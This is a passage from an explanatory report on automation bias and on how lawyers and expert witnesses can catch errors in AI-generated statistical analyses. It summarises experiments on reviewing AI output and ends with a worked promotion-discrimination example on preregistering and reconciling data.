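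Real errors are often not independent. One bad join can corrupt every figure in a table, so one report may contain no errors and another forty. The formula also gives a wrong footnote the same weight as a wrong headline figure, and it leaves out correct figures that the reviewer mistakenly changes. Its most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer's catch rate stays the same when the machine's error rate changes.

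### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than other evidence and to search less for contrary information. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. For example, an expert might keep the assistant's estimate of a 12% pay gap even though payslips in the file contradict it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system didn't flag a problem. For example, nobody asks about the missing warehouse staff because the assistant didn't mention them.

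Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people allocate limited attention. Goddard and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2012 review of automated decision aids, most of them clinical.

In 2019, Green and Chen gave participants a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithmic risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions, because participants anchored on the score.

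Those experiments mostly concerned alarms, scores and recommendations. A chat assistant also writes a fluent paragraph about its result, which might make the bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

There are two reasons to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as software improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and argues that checking highly accurate output can therefore cost more than checking less accurate output. Ibrahim and colleagues add that more capable systems make more convincing mistakes.

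An experiment with programmers partly supports this. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six small programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks, so the fault was obvious. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Although participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered just basic functionality, they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects.

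Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a single correct result came in between. One good result may have been enough to end the extra caution. The numbers are small and the two groups had partly different tasks, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Across all tasks, participants did no better on silent defects after an obvious failure than before one.

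In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI tool that was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. This fits the idea that success encourages reliance, but the study measured how much people used the tool, not what share of its errors they noticed.

Neither experiment shows how far a reviewer's catch rate would fall if the error rate in a statistical report fell from, say, 3% to 1%. The formula does set a limit on the harm. A reviewer who catches half of six errors leaves three. If better software halves the number of errors and the reviewer stops checking, three still remain, so the report is no worse than before. The report can get worse, however, if the reviewer was more careful to begin with. A reviewer who catches 90% of six errors leaves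 0.6 on average. If the software halves the errors but the reviewer then catches only 70% of them, 0.9 remain on average, and the report is less accurate even though the software improved.

### Missing flaws after a warning

The experiment that most resembles a lawyer reading an AI-produced analysis comes from marketing. For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development in the United States or Britain. All had a degree and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. In a survey for the same project, 18 of 26 professionals said they analysed data with tools like ChatGPT daily or weekly.

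The participants reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company. The tasks included choosing a model to predict sales, finding the best price between $800 and $1,200, and explaining sudden sales peaks. An older open model, Llama 3.1, wrote and ran the code. Participants saw only a plain-language account of its methods and results, which Virk and Liu had checked against the code and edited where necessary. Each analysis contained at least one flaw that a careful reader could find in the text.

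Virk and Liu worked hard to make participants suspicious of the AI. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best performers won a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay.

Participants found none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. On the pricing task, five of the ten noticed that the AI had tested only one price, $1,000, instead of the whole range. When asked to find the spending levels that would maximise sales, the AI considered only levels the company had already tried. Nobody pointed out that this ruled out raising the advertising budget above its previous maximum, an obvious idea for a marketer. Most participants also failed to notice that the explanation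 of the sales peaks ignored holidays.

Lack of technical training does not fully explain these results. Of the 79 flaws that participants identified, 72% involved technical content, so they could criticise statistics to some extent. But they struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar setting. They often commented on the general approach without examining its steps, as when one marketing associate praised the idea of comparing two models. They noticed faulty logic more often than missing elements, and no one named the variables that the AI should have added to predict sales. Some of their objections were wrong. Some participants seemed to have little interest in the method and wanted charts and recommendations.

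In a second survey of 18 new participants, setting out the AI's steps more clearly helped people notice the pricing flaw but did not help consistently elsewhere. Both samples are small, and the participants might have noticed more in their own companies' data. But the tendency to overlook omissions would be a serious problem in a pay case, because a table that leaves out part-timers contains no wrong number for a reader to notice.

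*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Virk and Liu's participants received a reminder of this risk on every task but still missed the flaws.

### Captions, charts and summaries

There is less research on machine-written descriptions of data than on advice. The most direct evidence comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its 90 participants, whose jobs involved data analysis, saw ten one-sentence statements about visits to a shopping website. Four of the statements were wrong in ways typical of AI. One gave the ratio of visits from the United States to visits from Colombia as over 2,000, when it was 1,844. Another attributed 45% of visitors aged 45 to 70 to email, when that was the share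 for visitors of all ages.

A third of the participants saw the statements with nothing to support them. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), they rated the correct statements 1.11 on average and the wrong ones 1.63. They had no way to check the statements, so they could hardly have told the correct ones from the wrong ones, but they leaned toward believing both when they could have chosen the neutral midpoint.

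Another third saw the statements beside the code and its printed results. Their average rating for the wrong statements fell to 0.03, close to neutral, while correct statements scored 2.40. The code helped, but it did not lead the group to reject the errors. This group rated the chatbot as a whole quite reliable, at 1.80, although four of its ten statements were wrong. Participants who saw a display that marked each error in red did much better. The experiment measured belief, so it does not show how many people would have copied the wrong statements into a report.

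People seem to take a chart's clean appearance as a sign of quality. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people without training in visualisation made charts by talking to ChatGPT. Many said they trusted the charts because they looked clear, including charts with design flaws they had not recognised. One participant, whose charts averaged 2.4 flaws each, called a chart "very understandable". Participants tried to verify the data only three times in the whole study. Asking ChatGPT for a second opinion would not have helped much, because it did not flag any of the 42 charts that were unusable or hard to use.

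Dashboards are the least studied of these. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a dashboard with a chat assistant for industrial decisions, but it measured how willing participants said they were to rely on each, not whether they accepted wrong outputs. Lawyers will not find a dependable figure for how often people believe a false "key insight" above a bar chart.

### Why people check, and why they don't

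For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), a team from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, though only 13% said "always".

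People who checked the tool's output mentioned bad experiences, important tasks, and fear of looking foolish or sending a client something wrong. One wrote, "Always as I am responsible for the results." People who didn't check said the task was unimportant, the tool had usually been right, or checking defeated the purpose of using it. Some had checked at first and stopped once they trusted the tool. These are self-reports, and the three attempts at verification in *Vibe Visualizing* suggest that people may check less often than they say, at least for charts.

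Eleven per cent said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Checking this way would expose an average salary of $4 million but not a 12% pay gap that should have been 7%, because both percentages are believable.

Knowing that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and deciding not to use it are separate steps, and a person can stop at any of them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes this distinction in a review of research on assistants that an organisation offers under its own name, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's research tool. The review found that nearly all the relevant studies measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether they had doubted or checked it. In one study with 77 participants, some of those who used the most wrong information had hesitated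 before accepting it.

General warnings had weak and mixed effects. In a randomised trial with medical students, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. An organisation's marketing may also weaken its warnings, since customers could reasonably think that a tool described as reliable has already been checked. Lawyers could reasonably think the same of an assistant licensed by their own firm, but Blanchard and colleagues found little direct research on whether an organisation's backing makes people less careful.

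A tool's test score is also a poor guide to how well people will do with it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their normal sources. A vendor's accuracy figure for a statistical assistant could likewise overstate how well a lawyer will do with it.

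### Trained professionals

The best evidence on how trained people respond to automated outputs comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the 82.3% fell to 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The figures are a weaker guide to hospital practice, where a real product would probably make fewer errors.

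Physicians who use language models often become more accurate overall but still follow some wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of medical questions correctly without a model and 82.6% with one. When they had the right answer and the model disagreed, they kept their answer 92% of the time if the model's advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% if it had one. Citations also helped them accept good advice, raising relative AI reliance from 34% to 77%. A reference to a respected journal could similarly lead an expert in a pay case to accept a wrong method.

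Wrong advice also did harm in other trials. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below what the professionals achieved unaided. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, which is discouraging for complex statistics. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials of physicians using language models, from 2024 to 2026. The later two found benefits, but physicians with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone in any of the three. Adding a qualified reviewer therefore does not guarantee a better result than the AI would produce alone.

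Some studies closer to practice found much less harm. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists went wrong by adopting an incorrect AI result in only 12 observations, 0.2% of the total. That is a share of all observations, not just those where the AI was wrong, so it can't be compared with an overreliance rate. If the AI had erred in 2% of all observations, the same 12 cases would mean an overreliance rate of about 10%. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could not distinguish notes by physicians who had used the chatbot's assessments from notes by those who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how physicians handled the chatbot's mistakes.

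Researchers have studied forensic examiners less than doctors. In the best-known experiment, published in 2012, Dror and colleagues inserted altered lists of candidate matches from a fingerprint database into the normal casework of 23 experienced examiners, who did not know which lists had been altered. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of the computer's list, even when the true match was further down. The experiment concerned search rankings, so it does not show how an examiner would treat a probability from a DNA program or a paragraph from a language model.

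### Jurors

Jurors usually see a finished chart without the code or data behind it. Jawwaad Johnson, who directs the Center for Jury Studies at the US National Center for State Courts, told Thomson Reuters that people often treat AI outputs as factual, which inflates their credibility. This is an experienced observer's opinion that few experiments have tested so far.

*Hypothetical Courtroom*, a mock-trial study, varied whether an expert witness had used AI. Participants read one of four written accounts of a case against a psychopathic defendant, then judged guilt, sentence and the expert's credibility. The accounts also differed in the type of scientific evidence and the expert's gender, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. The evidence was about the defendant's mind, not statistics, and reading a short account alone is very different from hearing cross-examination and deliberating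 with eleven other people.

Law and colleagues' participants who saw only unsupported statements tended to believe them, whether or not they were true. In some ways, these participants were closer to a juror looking at a chart. A juror may be more sceptical because a party to the dispute offered the chart, or less sceptical because a judge allowed it. Nobody has established which effect is larger for machine-produced statistics.

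### Experts who expect cross-examination

A testifying economist might reasonably object that none of this applies to experts. Participants in most reliance experiments had little at stake, and those in 20 of the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* were novices. An economist who signs a report in a pay case knows the subject, expects a rival economist to rerun the analysis, and may have to defend every choice under oath.

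There is a good theoretical argument for this objection. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) summarises work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who see overreliance as a choice in which people check only when the expected benefit exceeds the effort. Suppose checking a figure takes effort worth £1 to a reviewer, the machine is wrong 3% of the time, and a check catches half of the errors. The reviewer prevents about one error for every 67 figures checked, so checking is worthwhile only if each error would cost the reviewer more than about £67. If the machine is wrong 0.3% of the time, the threshold is about £667. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that, if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the machine improves. A small survey bonus would soon be too little.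 An expert's reputation could be worth far more than £667, so the prospect of cross-examination might keep an expert checking long after a survey participant had stopped.

An expert suffers for an error in automated output only if someone finds it. The prospect of cross-examination gives experts a strong incentive to check figures that a capable opponent will attack, but the incentive is weak when the opponent has no statistician or has never seen the AI prompts. Experts also have less reason to look for errors that help their client.

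The classic experiments on accountability are more than 25 years old, and their results were mixed. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in simulated flights with faulty automation. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that accountability reduced automation bias in a simulated task when participants had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

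Later research has mostly examined other questions. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies, which varied things such as warnings, sources and expressions of uncertainty. They list none that varied whether participants would have to justify their decisions later. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, respondents who felt responsible for their work said that this made them check, but a survey cannot show how well they checked.

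Court filings suggest that the threat of exposure does not always make people check AI output. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 instances of AI-invented material in legal proceedings by May 2026. This number does not give an error rate, because no one knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Some of the filings came from people without lawyers, but others came from lawyers who risked sanctions for citing nonexistent cases and whose opponents had every reason to look up their citations. Looking up a case takes minutes, while finding out that an average excludes everyone without a bonus takes much longer, so there is no obvious reason to expect professionals to do better with statistics.

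Skill does seem to help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference, so an expert's experience with the tool is a weaker qualification than knowledge of the subject. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier work performed. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but it is also what we would expect if people check more carefully after seeing their mistakes.

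The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects that they missed and gave a rating for. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display made people reviewing the work of AI agents faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Time was more informative than confidence, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A cross-examiner will therefore learn more by asking an expert how long the checking took and what it consisted of than by asking how sure the expert is of the result.

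## Which aids help people find errors

Someone checking an AI-produced pay table may have the table, a written account of the method, the code and the payroll file. Researchers have watched analysts choose where to start. They have also run experiments on aids meant to help people find errors, and at least one popular aid seems to make errors harder to find.

### Where analysts look

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues gave 22 employees of a large software company analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a 2023 tool that wrote and ran code. All of them analysed data at work, but 13 were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming. Each had to decide whether the AI had correctly answered a question from an imaginary intern.

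One side of the screen showed the AI's written explanation and its code. The other showed the original data, the code's intermediate tables, the result, and charts summarising each column. Participants could sort and filter the tables but could not ask the AI follow-up questions. Most of the answers were wrong in ways that a lawyer might easily miss. For example, the AI counted units instead of distinct products when asked how many items bought in November were later returned, and it left out everything labelled "Nivea Men" when asked for the top-rated Nivea products.

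In 41 of 52 checks, participants began by reading the explanation or the code to find out what the AI had done. They turned to the data more often once something looked wrong. On 17 of the 31 occasions when a participant had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed it, they examined the data next. One participant who suspected that the Nivea list was incomplete filtered the original table by brand and looked up individual products.

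Starting with the procedure can hide errors. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched. This kind of check compares the AI's work with the AI's account of it, so it won't catch a misreading that affects both.

People consulted different materials depending on their background. Software engineers tended to read the code, while people used to large spreadsheets looked at the data. One participant who did not know Python, the language of the code, still checked the analysis by working out the steps in SQL, a database language, and comparing them with the AI's comments. Others who could not follow the code preferred the written explanation or lost confidence in their own conclusions. Participants often noticed errors sooner when the AI had stated its assumptions, for example that it was "assuming"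 a column headed 2021 held each hotel's rank for that year. The tasks involved filtering, counting and averaging, so the study is a weaker guide to how people check a regression.

In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew their data much better. Ten scientists who study the arrangement of cells in tissue each spent about an hour analysing their own images with Anthropic's agent Claude Science. They consulted an image on 101 recorded occasions, the agent's explanation on 50 and its code on 31. All ten said an explanation and code would not be enough for them to trust a result they could not see.

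The agent produced only static pictures, and four of the scientists opened their data in napari, an image viewer that let them zoom in and switch markers on and off. One of them got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Another suspected an error, compared the output with the raw image and found the agent was right. The system also had a built-in AI reviewer, but participants usually only glanced at its comments.

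The scientists' knowledge of the tissue helped them judge the results. One could confirm a warning about a faulty channel because they knew the antibody for it had run out. But such knowledge can also lead people to explain away a real error. Another scientist attributed some unusually large cells to the type of tissue, when the cause was the unsuitable method the agent had used to outline them.

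Familiarity with the data probably explains much of the difference between the two groups, although their tools and tasks also differed. An economist who has worked with the payroll data for months is like the biologists. The instructing lawyer may be seeing the file for the first time and, like most of the analysts, will probably start with the explanation.

### Full documents, passages and explanations

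Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, measured how many errors people caught with each kind of material, which neither of the previous two studies did. They showed 162 American adults tables of facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Participants marked each entry correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. The researchers had used an AI to write plausible false answers, then edited them to match the style of the true ones.

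Each of the three groups of 54 had a different aid. The first could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the entry. The third saw a short explanation that a second AI wrote of why the answer was right or wrong.

| Aid | Seconds per answer | Correct judgments | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
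| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

Irons and colleagues show the share of wrong answers caught only in a chart, so the last column is calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures. The explanation group was the fastest but caught far fewer errors than either of the other groups, a statistically significant difference. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people with explanations also accepted nearly all of the correct answers. A firm that measured only overall accuracy could conclude that the explanations saved time with almost no drawback.

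Participants could not tell that they were missing more errors, as average confidence was almost the same in all three groups, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The explanation group also had more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group given the full article and 4.3 in the group given the passages.

If these rates held for a report with 200 figures, six of them wrong, a reviewer with AI explanations would miss between three and four errors, and a reviewer with passages would miss about one. Using passages would take about 25 minutes longer. The reviewer would also reject about 31 correct figures instead of four, and rechecking them would take more time. The extra work is probably worthwhile for evidence that an opponent will attack, but the rates may well be different when errors are this rare.

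Participants in the experiment expected the second AI to check each answer, but the researchers had told it to justify the answer. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. An AI told to look for faults might have helped more. Still, a lawyer who asks an assistant to "explain how you got 12%" is also asking for a justification. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and experts might rely less on the explanations.

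For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations and somewhat more accurate than people with passages, although the difference from passages could be due to chance. The weakness of passages is that a reader can't tell from three paragraphs what the rest of the document would have added. Similarly, ten sample payslips could confirm ten salaries without showing that the warehouse staff are missing.

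### When explanations help

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and showed them an AI's answer to each. When the answer was wrong and came without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with it 78.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 82.8% with an explanation alone and fell to 68.2% with links to sources alone. With both, it was 76.9%. Explanations also raised agreement with correct answers, from 67.2% to 78.2%.

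The links helped even though participants opened one only about a quarter of the time. Some participants said that sources made an answer more credible just by being there. This may be why the physicians in an earlier experiment followed more wrong advice when it included a citation. Sources reduce errors when people read them, but may otherwise only make an answer look better supported.

Some explanations did expose errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves than when they were consistent.

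In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found conditions in which explanations consistently helped. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

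The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference in small and medium mazes. Highlighted routes reduced overreliance more than written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by comparing how much effort three options take. A person can accept the AI's answer with no effort, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone. A small maze is easy to solve, so highlighting the route saves little effort. In a large maze, looking for a place where the route crosses a wall is far quicker than searching for the exit. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as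 much work as doing the task, which may be why explanations didn't help.

The earlier calculation about when checking is worthwhile can show why explanations work in both directions. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a figure is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss the error would cause and c is the cost of the check. In the earlier example, where p was 3%, d was 50% and c was £1, the threshold for L was about £67. An aid that cuts the cost of an equally good check to £0.20 lowers this threshold to about £13. But suppose an explanation cuts the cost to £0.50 and is so persuasive that the check now catches only 10% of errors. The threshold then rises to about £167. The check is quicker, but it is worth making for fewer figures.

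In the maze, anyone could see where a wrong route crossed a wall. An explanation of a pay analysis usually has no such visible sign of an error. The sentence "I compared the average pay of all male and female employees" reads the same whether or not the code dropped everyone without a bonus. It is easy to read, but checking it still means going to the data. The explanations in the CSIRO experiment had the same problem, because the group that saw them could not open the article. The cost account therefore seems to reconcile the two sets of results, as long as "cost" means the effort of finding an error and not just of reading the explanation.

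Virk and Liu warned marketers and offered them a bonus, but the marketers still overlooked omissions. It isn't clear that easier checking would have helped, because they did not know what to look for.

A list of the task's requirements may help people find errors. In one of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people judged an agent's answers using different summaries of its work. They found the most errors, and were happiest, with a summary organised around what the task required, and found the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A later display that combined these lessons did not meaningfully improve accuracy, so the advantage of listing requirements is still uncertain.

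Interactive explanations might also make checking easier. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared them with ordinary step-by-step text. For most types of error, people judged the AI's reasoning more accurately with the interactive versions, but the differences for individual types were not statistically significant.

### Marking what the AI is unsure about

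Some tools highlight doubtful parts of an answer, give a confidence percentage, or use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". These marks are meant to direct readers' attention to the parts most likely to be wrong. Results have been mixed. Kim and colleagues report that some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on AI appropriately and others did not. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges lowered trust and made users more accurate.

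Marks can help people find errors only if the errors are marked. In Law and colleagues' experiment, the most helpful display marked every false statement, but no tool in real use can be guaranteed to do that. If an AI assistant misreads monthly pay as annual pay, it may not mark the resulting average as uncertain, and a reader may then assume the figure is correct.

Lee, Lam and colleagues (*VArify*, 2026) deliberately left out a certainty score when they designed a tool for checking AI answers about food and disease. Their system calculated how closely a name in the question matched a name in its database, but a close match does not mean the answer is right. They decided that combining such measures into one score would suggest a reliability that nobody had established.

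A lawyer who sees "95% confidence" beside a figure could also mistake the assistant's certainty score for a confidence interval. A confidence interval doesn't show whether the assistant read the salary column correctly.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people so that they think before accepting an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. AI software may make users wait for the answer or ask them to record their own judgment first. Before opening the AI's report, an economist could write down how many employees the comparison should include and which average suits the claim. If the economist wrote 1,000 and the report covers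 640, the discrepancy is easy to see.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did. As Vasconcelos and colleagues note, participants also became less willing to accept correct advice, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing helped most among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Many expert witnesses presumably have this trait, but a tired trainee reviewing tables may not.

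Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. None of the three forcing designs reduced the bias that came from the AI's recommendations.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's also gives little protection when both make the same mistake. Hugie and colleagues describe a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that matched their own initial errors. Similarly, an economist who forgets to include part-time workers is unlikely to notice that an AI's analysis omits them too.

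Lee and colleagues tried a gentler form of forcing. In their first study, five people used an ordinary chat window beside tables of evidence. Participants tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for support. One skipped the check when an answer matched expectations. The redesigned tool shows a summary of the evidence first, and users must tick a box certifying that they have reviewed it before the answer appears. When six people with experience in food science used this tool, some inspected the evidence before revealing the answer. The study did not measure whether they caught more errors than they would have without the delay, and people can learn to tick a box without reading.

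### What a reviewer should receive

Busy lawyers usually get a chart, a conclusion and a fluent paragraph on the method. On this evidence, that is close to the worst combination, because the paragraph makes readers more likely to accept the conclusion without making any figure easier to check. None of the main experiments tested lawyers or testifying experts, so the case for giving them something better is partly inference.

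The first page of an AI-generated analysis could list the question and each assumption as separate items to confirm or reject, such as "part-time staff excluded", "bonuses included" and "average means median". A lawyer can check this list against the pleadings without reading any code. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which a data analysis was easier for users to verify when it was divided into editable goals and assumptions.

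Each important figure should come with a link to the records behind it and a count of the records at every step. If 1,000 employees enter the analysis and 640 remain after the program adds the bonuses, the reviewer can easily see that 360 were dropped. The reviewer also needs the whole payroll file, because a selection of supporting records cannot show what the analysis left out. An expert will probably want the code too, and will want the file in a familiar program, as the biologists did.

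Reviewers can first note what a result should look like and read the AI's own explanation last. Doing this for every number in a long report would be slow and unpopular, so it makes sense to do it only for the few figures the case depends on.

Lawyers' preferences are a poor way to choose between review tools. Participants in the CSIRO experiment rated the AI explanations 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness, the passages 4.3 and the full article 4.1, but they caught the fewest errors with the AI explanations.

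## How to check an analysis before it is served

An expert's report is easy to correct until the lawyers serve it (formally deliver it to the other side). Before then, the expert can run several checks, each of which finds errors the others miss.

Suppose a group of women sue their 900-person company for passing them over for promotion. Their expert, an economist, gives last year's personnel file to an AI assistant and asks whether men were more likely to be promoted. The assistant replies, with correct arithmetic, that the company promoted 18% of the men (90 of 500) and 12% of the women (48 of 400), that men were "50% more likely" to be promoted, and that the difference is statistically significant (p-value about 0.013). It adds that the company's process disadvantages women.

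### Writing the plan before seeing the results

Before anyone calculates a promotion rate, the economist should write down what the analysis will compare and how. One page may be enough. It should cover which staff count as candidates, what period the analysis covers, whether a regrading counts as a promotion, which statistical test the economist will use, and which alternative versions of the analysis the report will include regardless of their results.

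The economist has to read the company's promotion policy to decide who counts as a candidate. Suppose it requires two years' service. Then 50 men and 100 women in the file were not eligible for promotion. Without them, the promotion rates are 20% for men (90 of 450) and 16% for women (48 of 300). The gap shrinks from six percentage points to four and the p-value rises to about 0.17, so the result is no longer statistically significant.

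An economist who knew the policy from the start would have compared eligible staff as a matter of course. An economist who learns of it after seeing the 0.013 has a client who would prefer the original figure, while the company's economist has a motive to search for exclusions that shrink the gap. Either may decide honestly, but a court can't easily tell whether they did.

Reworking an analysis until a significant result appears is called *p-hacking*. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) describe how researchers at Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab repeatedly sliced and reanalysed their data. Journals retracted 18 of the lab's papers, and its director, Brian Wansink, resigned.

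Scientists guard against p-hacking by *preregistration*, filing a dated plan with a registry before they collect any data. Kaye and Stern suggest that pretrial procedures could sometimes require parties to specify their analysis in advance too. This is harder in an employment case, because the company already has the data and the women's lawyers may know roughly what it shows before they hire an economist. One solution is to send the economist everything in the file except who won promotion, and to send those outcomes only after the economist has written and dated the plan.

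A precise plan also leaves the assistant less to guess. Gu and colleagues expect AI tools to keep misreading requests however good the models become, because ordinary language is ambiguous. "Promotion rate among staff with two years' service on 1 January" is much harder to misread than "are men more likely to be promoted?"

The plan won't reveal mistakes in carrying it out, and the economist may find good reasons to depart from it. The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) ask statisticians to disclose which analyses they planned, which they did not, and any multiple comparisons they made. The economist can therefore include an unplanned analysis, as long as the report labels it as unplanned.

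### Tracing the data and reconciling totals

The personnel file is an extract from a larger system. The economist needs to know who chose what to extract, when they did it and which filters they used. The next step is to compare the file's totals with a record from another source, such as the payroll.

Suppose the payroll shows 143 people moving up a grade last year, but the personnel file shows only 138 promotions. The five missing promotions are few in a workforce of 900, but if all five went to women, the women's promotion rate was 13.25%, and the p-value for the assistant's original comparison rises from 0.013 to about 0.053, just above the conventional 5% threshold.

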